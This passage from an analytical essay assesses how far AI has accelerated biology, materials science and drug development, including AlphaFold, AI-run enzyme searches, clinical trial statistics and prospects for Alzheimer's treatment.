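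Medicine has gained less from AI. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules act on a protein and found no matching rise in early drug research. Their data were noisy, covered only three years and left out tests that drug companies keep private. According to Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, papers linked to AlphaFold are twice as likely as others in structural biology to be cited in clinical articles, but individual researchers who used it had no such increase. AI-designed drugs have reached human trials by various routes, and AlphaFold's contribution to them is hard to isolate.

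AlphaFold is the best test so far of what happens when AI makes one expensive step of biology almost free. Research on the affected proteins grew by less than half, far short of a tenfold increase. Three years is a short time, but the result is consistent with most of the remaining steps still running at their old speed.

### Gene editing and automated laboratories

The discovery that Amodei announced in September 2026 began with a search through existing data. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model one instruction, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA, the molecule that carries working copies of genes, back into DNA. One AI agent planned and ran each task while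 another reviewed it. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to Anthropic's scientists.

One report described a system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. An AI agent was reading the raw sequence beside the gene for an unusual enzyme when it noted a repeating pattern that it could see "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern resembles the one that led biologists to CRISPR, but the genes that normally accompany CRISPR are missing. Anthropic's laboratory then showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In CRISPR, such RNAs guide the enzyme to the DNA it cuts.

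The scientists have not shown that the new enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and they don't know what the system does for the virus. To turn it into a gene editor, they would have to make it act on a DNA sequence of their choice and work safely in human cells. The few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA, which is a good reason to look further. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the work as early results from a research group the company formed that spring. The search saved time in spotting the unusual system, but most of the biological work remains to be done.

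Other groups have let AI choose the experiments. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, researchers led by James Zou at Stanford described a "virtual lab" in which one AI agent directed a team of others and a human gave occasional advice. The agents designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes Covid-19. People made and tested them, and two bound better to recent variants while still binding strongly to the original virus.

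In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a series of experiments with less human handling. GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of producing a test protein had fallen by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. The protein glows, so a machine can read the yield directly, and the reactions take hours. Both teams chose problems with a fast physical check. Their results are good evidence that AI can plan a series of experiments, but little evidence about questions where each round takes a year.

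### Materials

Materials researchers also have large databases, though many entries come from physics calculations rather than measured samples. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME, trained on such data, had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, 381,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection the following year and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Some of the compounds contained rare radioactive elements that make practical use unlikely.

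A dispute also broke out over A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and used X-rays to identify the products. In 2023 the team reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that it had made no new materials. They argued that many of the products were known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed that each atom had a fixed place. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better and said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots had sped up synthesis, but the automated analysis could not reliably tell new compounds from known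 ones.

The most striking evidence that AI speeds up materials research is no longer credible. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a trial among 1,018 scientists at a large American company. He wrote that those who received an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and leading economists praised the paper. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

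### The missing data bank

The AI publication Transformer has made the critics' case most directly. DeepMind had a large, clean archive, knew exactly what output it wanted and could check the answers, but "there is no Cancer Data Bank". For cancer, the useful output could be anything from a pill to a living-cell therapy. Measuring everything inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't follow one tumour cell as it becomes resistant to a drug. Old laboratory records can't fill the gap, because they were kept in notebooks and obsolete software and often lack the details a model would need.

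The Cancer Genome Atlas holds molecular profiles of tumours from more than 11,000 patients and 33 types of cancer. Such collections mostly record what a tumour looked like when a surgeon removed it. They contain much less information about how it arose or what a different treatment would have done.

Supporters reply that AI could direct the collection of the missing data. Amodei's virtual biologist would do this, and a growing number of biotechnology companies have begun to do so with today's tools. Jory Bell, an investor at Playground Global, told Transformer that he favours companies working where no dataset exists, if they have a distinctive way of creating one. In 2025 Vevo Therapeutics released measurements of gene activity in 100 million cells, covering 50 cancer cell lines and about 1,100 drugs and other small molecules. The Protein Data Bank took half a century to build, partly because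 thousands of laboratories each chose their own targets. A coordinated effort, with AI picking the most informative experiment each time, could be much quicker.

That reply is convincing for cells in a dish, where a laboratory can run thousands of tests at once. It is much weaker for ageing, where researchers need to measure how long an animal or a person lives. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of a primate's lifespan. An early marker that predicts lifespan would help, and AI might find one, but researchers would need lifespan data to confirm it.

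| Field | Do good data already exist? | Can anyone check an answer quickly without the physical world? | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes, by computer if the proof is formal | 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems resolved in six months |
| Software flaws | Yes | Yes | Sharp rise in flaws found, much smaller rise in flaws exploited |
| Optimisation | Yes | Yes | No clear acceleration by August 2026 |
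| Protein structure | Yes | Yes, against structures already measured | 15% to 40% more basic research on newly revealed proteins, no clear rise in early drug research |
| Laboratory biology | In part | No, though some experiments take only hours | A possible gene-editing system and cheaper protein production |
| Materials | In part, much of it calculated | Only for predicted stability | Many candidates, few of proven use |
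| Cancer and ageing | Mostly snapshots | No | No comparable acceleration |

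## Can AI shorten the road from a discovery to an approved drug?

AI has already shortened the laboratory work that comes before human trials. Nobody has yet shown that it makes the trials much faster, and they take most of the time. Amodei expects AI to design drugs so effective that they pass trials more often and finish them sooner. Many people who run trials find the higher pass rate plausible but doubt that trials will finish sooner.

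### From target to approval

Drug developers begin with a target, usually a protein that helps to cause a disease. Chemists search for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then alter it until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and lasts long enough in the body. The best version becomes the candidate, which laboratories test in animals, usually rats or mice and one larger species, to learn which doses do harm. A 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly assumed that these steps take five and a half years.

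Human tests follow in three phases. In the United States, companies must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the first phase, and the agency reviews the evidence again after the third. The table gives the figures from the FDA's public guide, as collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and the pass rates for 2011 to 2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body.

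| Stage | Main question | People | Length in the FDA guide | Share that move on (FDA guide) | Share that moved on, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | 58% |
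| Review | Does the evidence justify approval? | None | Not given | Not given | 91% |

The two sets of pass rates differ most in phase 3, but multiplying the phases together gives similar overall rates, 6% to 7% for the guide and about 8% for the industry count. In the industry count, most drugs fail in phase 2, the first real test of whether changing the target helps sick people. A molecule can hit its target perfectly and still fail there because the target has little effect on the disease.

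The industry body also found that an average of 10.5 years passed between the start of phase 1 and approval, well beyond the trial lengths in the FDA's guide. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* put the typical time at 7 to 8 years. Much of the extra time comes from work around the trials. Companies must find hospitals, recruit patients, clean data, write documents and decide whether to pay for the next phase.

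AI can already speed up some of that work. The drug company Enveda used Claude to draft in four hours a regulatory document that normally takes people about three months, according to 龙's article *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In a test on 1,061 pages of manufacturing files, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed, and cut the reviewers' time from more than 25 hours to under three. A scientific review described in Nordqvist's *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (2026) concluded that AI could also help recruit patients and decide sooner whether a drug deserves more testing, once researchers have validated the tools.

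Saving hours on documents doesn't always speed up a drug's approval by the same amount, because a company can write many of them while a trial is still running. When Anthropic launched its product for biologists in October 2025, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads its life sciences work, said that AI speeds up analysis and paperwork but cannot shorten the trials themselves, according to Dataconomy.

### Eroom's law

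Drug research became less productive for sixty years while its tools improved enormously. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady doubling of chip density.

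Over the same period, each chemist became able to make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Scannell and colleagues offered several reasons why this didn't help. Each new drug has to improve on existing ones, many of which are now cheap. Regulators became more cautious after each safety scandal, companies grew used to solving problems by spending, and researchers put too much faith in screening huge numbers of molecules against single proteins.

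This history gives reason to doubt that cheap molecule design will produce cheap drugs. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley showed with a mathematical model that a small gain in how well a laboratory test predicts results in people can help more than testing ten or a hundred times as many molecules. If AI mainly produces more candidates, there is little reason to expect it to reverse the trend. An AI that could predict which candidates will work in people would remove the main cause of failure.

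The decline also stopped around 2010, before modern AI had much influence on the field. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues suggested in 2020 that better genetic evidence about the causes of disease had helped, as had a shift towards rare diseases and cancers and regulators' greater willingness to approve drugs.

### Why a stronger drug needs a smaller trial

In his 2024 essay, Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. He wrote that drugs that work very well move faster, citing the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. He considered about a year from start to finish realistic for such a drug.

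The statistics support him on the number of patients. Effect size, written d, is the difference between the average result with the drug and without it, divided by the normal variation between patients. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit (80% power) and will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of patients they need in each arm of a two-arm trial is roughly:

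n ≈ 16 / d²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. A drug with a small effect (d = 0.2) needs about 390 patients per arm, while one with a conventionally large effect (d = 0.8) needs about 25. Because the formula divides by d², a drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth as many patients.

A stronger drug cuts a trial's length by a smaller proportion than it cuts the number of patients. If doctors can judge a drug only after two years of treatment, and clinics recruit 20 patients a month, the weak drug's 780 patients take 39 months to recruit and the trial ends in month 63. The strong drug needs only 50 patients, recruited in two and a half months, so its trial ends after about 26 months. That saves about three years, but a trial of even a perfect drug would take at least two years, because each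 patient must be treated for that long.

A strong drug can shorten that wait if its benefit builds up steadily. Suppose the difference between the two arms reaches d = 0.8 at two years, and patients vary by the same amount throughout. At six months the difference is a quarter as large, or d = 0.2, which a trial with 390 patients per arm could detect. The trial would be shorter but need more patients. This approach fails when a benefit appears late, and an effect that is clear at six months may not last.

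The Covid-19 vaccines were an extreme case of this exchange. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and volunteers received the first mRNA vaccine on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech started the main stage of their trial on 27 July, had final results on 18 November and received emergency authorisation from the FDA on 11 December. Their vaccine was about 95% effective, but few volunteers caught the disease in those months, so the companies needed more than 43,000 of them to collect 170 cases, of which 162 were in the placebo group.

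Several other conditions made this possible. Governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped trial phases that they would normally run one after another. The virus was spreading fast, and a vaccinated person was protected within weeks. Researchers had spent about 15 years on the underlying chemistry. Any vaccine against a common infection could in principle follow the same path, but trials for diseases that develop over decades would not give an answer in four months, even with more money and volunteers.

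### Success rate and speed

While discussing clinical trials with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that they might take one year as AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses the chance that a drug passes its trials with the time those trials take.

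Suppose 100 drugs enter human testing this year and testing takes eight years. At today's success rate of about 10%, ten of them would reach patients in year eight. If AI raised the rate to 50%, 50 would reach patients, but still in year eight.

For patients whose disease has no treatment, a higher success rate in trials shortens the average wait for one, although never to less than the length of one trial programme. If companies try one drug at a time and each attempt takes eight years, the average wait for a success is 80 years at a 10% success rate but 16 years at 50%. If they try five drugs at once, the chance that at least one works is 41% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher.

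Teslo's best evidence comes from osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones that mainly affects women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as these women do. The test screens out so many poor candidates that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. People hope AI will make it possible to screen drugs this well for other diseases.

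Companies have nonetheless largely abandoned the field, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are uncommon even among people at high risk, so a phase 3 trial enrols 10,000 to 16,000 participants, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

The osteoporosis case is strong evidence that reliable prediction alone doesn't make trials short. It is weaker evidence about drugs with much larger effects, because testing in rats raised the chance of success without necessarily producing stronger drugs. Stronger drugs need smaller trials when the trial counts events such as fractures. If 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year, a standard formula shows that a three-year trial needs about 11,700 people to detect a drug that prevents a fifth of fractures, but only about 1,450 to detect one that prevents half.

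Amodei's argument still holds in that form, but a new drug usually has to compete with good existing ones. Teslo notes that the trials compare new drugs with the standard treatment, which already prevents many fractures, so there is less room for a large improvement.

Her other argument is that AI needs more data from human trials to make better predictions. AI systems for drug design learn mostly from cells and animals, which predict human responses poorly, and only trials can supply the missing human data. Small early trials show how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds, while large phase 3 trials mainly confirm whether it works. She therefore thinks researchers would have to run many more trials before trials could become a formality.

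Trial length also affects which diseases companies invest in. Teslo cites a 2015 analysis of cancer research which found that blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts early signs of benefit, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The analysis also estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes discovery cheap and trials stay slow, companies have an incentive to choose the diseases for which trials give results soonest.

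### AI-designed drugs in human trials

As of October 2026, the tracker listed no AI-discovered or AI-designed drug with full FDA approval. There is also no agreed definition of an AI drug, because AI may have chosen the target, designed the molecule or only predicted one of its properties.

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count of clinical trial results for AI-discovered molecules in 2024. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, or nearly 90%, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded, close to the usual range, but with so few molecules the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If both rates held and phase 3 went as usual, the overall chance of approval would roughly double.

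The pattern makes sense because AI is good at predicting whether a molecule will dissolve, last in the body or poison the liver, all of which matter in phase 1. Phase 2 depends more on whether biologists have understood the disease. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) also warned that the early advantage might not hold up in later testing. Verge Genomics used AI to help identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but the treatment got no further than an early trial.

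Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the clearest test of an AI-made drug, since AI proposed both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week phase 2a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo, but each of those groups had only about 18 patients. Two earlier drugs for the disease, pamrevlumab and zinpentraxin alfa, also looked promising in phase 2 and then failed in phase 3.

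Insilico says it needed about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate, a step that usually takes several years. Phase 1 began in early 2022. Phase 3 began in September 2026 and is planned to treat about 320 patients in China for a year each. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. One lead investigator expects approval three to four years after phase 3 began if all goes well. Human testing would then have taken about eight years, no shorter than usual.

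The drug closest to approval, zasocitinib, shows that a large effect doesn't guarantee a small trial. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, a pill for the immune skin disease psoriasis, and Takeda now owns it. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. About ten patients in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that the phase 3 programme included nearly 3,000 people.

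Safety explains much of the difference. International guidelines ask companies to give a drug for long-term use in non-fatal diseases to about 1,500 people, including at least 100 for a full year. A trial that treats 25 people has a 78% chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in a hundred. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one in a thousand. Companies also want to show doctors that a drug is better than its rivals, and Takeda ran a separate trial comparing zasocitinib with a Bristol Myers Squibb pill. Gardner reported that zasocitinib did better (*Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026).

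Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). So even a drug with a very large effect, a 16-week endpoint and a priority review will have taken more than six years to get from identification to a decision. How much credit AI deserves for the drug is also disputed. Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its research chief, Peter Tummino, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

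Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's company, has not begun human trials. Hassabis had said its drugs would be in the clinic by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). He told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work (Quartz, 2026). On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and described positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease, with trials still to come.

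Anthropic has moved from selling software to developing drugs. It paid $400 million for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*. The Decoder reported that it would work on early drug development for diseases that other companies consider unprofitable. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) revealed its biology laboratory in September. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and its own work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

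That work came from Mithril Medicine, a company that Cody Tranbarger ran alone. Claude helped him manage contracts and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, and he took one treatment from an idea to encouraging results in mice in less than 18 months. Anthropic bought the company and expects to be ready for human trials no earlier than the end of 2028. If the regulatory pipeline then takes the 7 to 8 years that Amodei estimates, approval would come between late 2035 and late 2036, at the very end of his decade. Drugs for rare diseases can move faster, because regulators accept smaller trials where there are few patients and no good treatment.

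### The industry's answer to "less than a decade"

Amodei's November 2026 forecast that four groups of diseases would be "relics of the past" within a decade drew quick replies from people who develop drugs. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back on Dario Amodei* (Marcus, 2026) collects many of them. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, but several of the people he quotes are enthusiastic about AI.

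Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, thought such an outcome would be amazing but "not likely". He said the map of biology is still largely blank and that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that sets the pace. He expects steady, incremental progress. Ricks has a commercial interest in how people see his industry, but he does not oppose AI. Lilly and the chip company Nvidia are building a $1 billion drug discovery laboratory together, according to Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix*.

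Eric Topol, a cardiologist and one of the best-known advocates of AI in medicine, called curing all these diseases in ten years "impossible". Rich Law thought AI would probably deliver a few better drugs slightly faster in that time, and said that data exist for less than 1% of biology. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, pointed out that a drug that enters trials now will reach patients in the 2030s. He thought turning advanced cancer into a chronic condition was realistic.

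According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Pfizer Touts Gradual AI Integration* (2026), MIT Technology Review argued on 4 December that curing humanity's ills within a decade is impossible because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip. The magazine added that no technology company has ever created a successful drug company, which also needs factories, regulatory experts and thousands of sales staff.

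Seven years of testing does not by itself rule out meeting the ten-year deadline, since a drug that entered trials by late 2029 could win approval by late 2036. The deadline is much harder to meet with the 10.5-year average, because the necessary drugs would have to be in trials already. Even on the shorter figure, researchers have about three years to find cures for Alzheimer's, heart disease, most cancers and most mental illness. Almost all of those drugs would then have to pass at the first attempt, and they would still have to reach patients after approval.

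Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company uses AI "for everything", including summarizing thousands of safety reports, and wants to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. But he also said, "This isn't solved in a day by AI." Pfizer is much bolder on its website, where it looks ahead to cutting development timelines "from years to months" in the decade after the next five years.

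According to The Decoder, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan said that AI could cut drug development from 12 years to seven or eight and raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. Fortune (2026) reported that Fiona Marshall, who heads the company's biomedical research, thought AI might eventually take five years off discovery but could not bypass human safety trials. Five years off discovery would account for all the time Narasimhan said AI could save, so the two estimates are consistent with human trials taking about as long as they do now.

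By these estimates, AI would make the development of each drug about 1.6 times faster, far short of tenfold. A tenfold increase in the number of approved drugs is easier to imagine. If the success rate doubled, that would take five times as many candidates, which AI could plausibly supply, though hospitals would also need to find far more patients for trials.

### Changing the rules

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei accepts that better drugs won't be enough to speed up approval. He argues that the FDA and its European counterpart built their systems assuming that most candidates fail and many are unsafe, and that a surge of good ones would "jam or overload" those systems. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods, so they can adopt these as soon as the methods work.

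His proposals could save time at different stages of drug development. AI predictions of toxicity could replace some animal studies and save months before phase 1. The FDA announced in 2025 that it would phase out some animal testing. Better dose predictions could spare companies from testing a wide range of doses in patients.

A trial with a synthetic control arm would compare treated patients with records of similar people instead of a placebo group. In the earlier weak-drug example, that would cut the number of patients from 780 to 390 and save about a year and a half of recruitment, but the two-year wait would remain. It would also give up randomisation, which protects a trial against hidden differences between the groups. Losing that protection is a small risk when a drug's effect is dramatic but a serious one when the effect is modest.

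Only a surrogate endpoint, another of his proposals, shortens the wait itself. A trial that can measure a blood marker after six months does not need to follow patients until they fall ill. Surrogates can mislead, though. In the 1980s doctors gave certain heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because they reasonably believed that irregular heartbeats caused sudden death. When researchers ran a proper trial, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the number of deaths. Even if an AI found a promising marker in old data, researchers would still have to compare it with real outcomes before relying on it.

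Amodei also wants new and more flexible routes to accelerated approval for treatments that "work really well out of the blue". That is reasonable for drugs with an obvious benefit, but it would have little effect on drugs whose benefit takes years to appear. His proposals also assume that AI will make drugs safer and more predictable. The phase 1 results are encouraging but early evidence for this.

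Teslo starts with small, early-phase trials. In Australia, most can go ahead once an ethics committee of clinicians and scientists has approved them. The company only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, an ethics board and the FDA both review the plan. Teslo's informal interviews with industry leaders suggest that Australian sites can start dosing patients about twice as fast. She would bring the Australian approach to most first human tests of ordinary pills, and keep the FDA's closer control over high-risk treatments such as new gene therapies.

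The gain for any single drug would be modest, perhaps months out of eight years, and the estimate comes from interviews rather than a measured comparison. The larger gain would come over repeated rounds of human testing, because if each started sooner, researchers and their AI models would learn sooner what works in people, which could raise the success rate in later phases. The reform needs no advance in AI and could begin at once, whereas most of Amodei's proposals depend on unproven methods.

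Neither reform would do much for osteoporosis until regulators accept a quicker endpoint than fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density qualified as one. Different companies held the trial data, few funders would pay for a result that every competitor could use, and the regulatory process was long and unclear. These problems, rather than the science, caused the delay. AI could help with the analysis, but companies would still have to share their data. If researchers began to qualify a surrogate for ageing in 2027 and took as long, it would be ready in 2039.

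## Could Alzheimer's disease be prevented or cured within ten years?

A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease could win approval by late 2036, but only if scientists find the right target almost at once and nearly every later step matches the fastest on record. Drugs that slow the disease already exist, and better ones may arrive within the decade. A cure for people who have already lost much of their memory is far less likely, because nobody has shown how to restore the nerve cells that the disease destroys.

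### Plaques, tangles and the silent years

Alzheimer's is the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory and thinking severe enough to disrupt daily life. In an earlier stage, called mild cognitive impairment, people have noticeable lapses but can still manage on their own. Two kinds of deposit in the brain define the disease. Amyloid plaques are clumps of a protein fragment, beta-amyloid, that collect between nerve cells. Tau tangles are twisted threads of another protein, tau, that form inside the cells.

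Amyloid plaques appear in the brain long before the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. In a 2017 interview with JAMA, a medical journal, the geneticist Rudolph Tanzi put the gap at 10 to 15 years, and some estimates reach 20. Tangles then spread through the regions that handle memory, and nerve cells die. The disease is well advanced by the time a doctor diagnoses it.

According to the amyloid cascade hypothesis, the build-up of amyloid sets off the rest of the disease. The best evidence for it is genetic. Rare mutations in three genes involved in making beta-amyloid cause Alzheimer's, often in middle age, while another mutation, discovered in Icelanders, reduces amyloid production and protects its carriers.

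There is also strong evidence against the simple view that amyloid causes Alzheimer's. Inherited cases make up less than 5% of the total, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Natural Products Drug Discovery in Neurodegenerative Therapies*, and tau and cell loss match patients' symptoms more closely than amyloid does. The neuroscientist Karl Herrup told the podcast makers Aventine that about 30% of elderly people with no symptoms have enough amyloid for a diagnosis. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the brain's immune system, blood vessels and fats also play a part, and nobody knows for certain which step in the disease a drug must prevent.

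Defenders of the hypothesis reply that most trials have treated people too late. Tanzi compared this to giving a cholesterol pill to someone who already has heart failure. If he is right, clearing amyloid years before symptoms should work much better than clearing it afterwards.

### Two drugs that slow the decline

Doctors can already prescribe two antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, that clear amyloid plaques. The main trial of each enrolled people with confirmed amyloid and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Researchers tracked them on the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), for which a clinician interviews the patient and a relative and scores six areas of life. The total runs from 0 to 18, and higher is worse.

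| | Lecanemab (Clarity AD) | Donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Treatment | Infusion every two weeks | Infusion every four weeks, until plaques clear |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27% slower) | 0.70 points (29% slower) |
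| Brain swelling on scans, drug against placebo | 12.6% against 1.7% | 24.0% against 2.1% |

In each trial, the difference was equal to about five months of decline at the placebo group's rate. Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but investigators in the donanemab trial linked three deaths to the treatment.

Whether patients notice the benefit is in dispute. In April 2026 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of seven anti-amyloid antibodies in 20,342 people. Its summary, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, concluded that the drugs probably make little to no difference to memory and thinking after 18 months. Of every 1,000 people treated, 119 developed brain swelling, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo.

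Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reported that only two of the review's 17 trials tested the drugs now in use, one for each drug. Twelve tested drugs that missed their main goal, and the other three tested aducanumab, which its maker later withdrew. Bart De Strooper of University College London said that averaging failures with successes turned progress into "statistical noise".

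De Strooper's objection to the pooling is sound, but the benefit of the two approved drugs is still small. Robert Howard, also of University College London, put the typical gain in individual trials at about 2% of the tests' range, below the accepted thresholds for a worthwhile effect. Many clinicians consider a one-point difference on the CDR-SB meaningful, and neither drug produced that in its main trial. The pooled effect size for the CDR-SB was about 0.12, and detecting an effect that small takes roughly 1,100 patients per arm.

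The benefit may grow with time. EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) reported a gap of 2.05 points after five years for lecanemab (brand name Leqembi). The gap would have been about 1.5 points if it had kept widening at the same rate as in the first 18 months. But the placebo phase ended at 18 months, so the companies had to compare their patients with people from outside studies. Patients who stay in a trial for five years are probably healthier than those who drop out, which would make the drug look better than it is.

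### Failures and new candidates

In November 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, had failed to slow Alzheimer's in two trials with 3,808 participants. In medical records, people who took such drugs had appeared to develop dementia less often. Semaglutide improved some biological markers of the disease, but patients who took it declined as fast as those on placebo.

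A year later AR1001, a daily pill meant to increase blood flow to the brain, missed its main goal in a phase 3 trial of 1,535 patients. The drug slowed decline by 31% among patients taking no other Alzheimer's drug, according to pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026). Subgroup results like this often arise by chance, and the company is asking the FDA whether there is still a route to approval.

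The most promising new drug, Biogen's diranersen, is a short strand of synthetic genetic material that stops cells from making the protein tau. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spine. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reported that patients on the lowest dose, 60 milligrams twice a year, declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those first assigned to placebo. The difference of 1.09 points is the largest yet for a drug of this kind, but these patients still got worse.

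Bell (2026), in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs*, noted that nobody could explain why higher doses had done no better in the earlier results from the same trial. A real effect usually grows with the dose, so luck may account for part of the benefit. Phase 3 should begin in 2027. If recruitment takes a year, treatment two years and review another year, approval could come in about 2031. That would be a useful advance within Amodei's decade, but it would only slow the disease.

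Most Alzheimer's drugs in trials do not target amyloid. PharmaVoice (2026) reported 158 drugs in 192 trials. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation (2026) put the number of drugs ten years earlier at 93. UNLV, the university of the count's lead author, reported that only 18% of the 158 target amyloid and that 56 are existing drugs for other conditions.

According to *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics*, 99.6% of Alzheimer's drug candidates failed between 2002 and 2012. At that rate, developers would need about 173 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one approval. The odds today should be better, partly because scans and blood tests now confirm that participants have the disease. In some earlier antibody trials, about a quarter of the patients tested for amyloid plaques had none.

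### Would better measurement find the cause?

That improvement is a small example of what Amodei expects from AI. He thinks Alzheimer's has been hard to explain because its biology is complex, and that better tools for isolating individual biological effects would reveal the cause.

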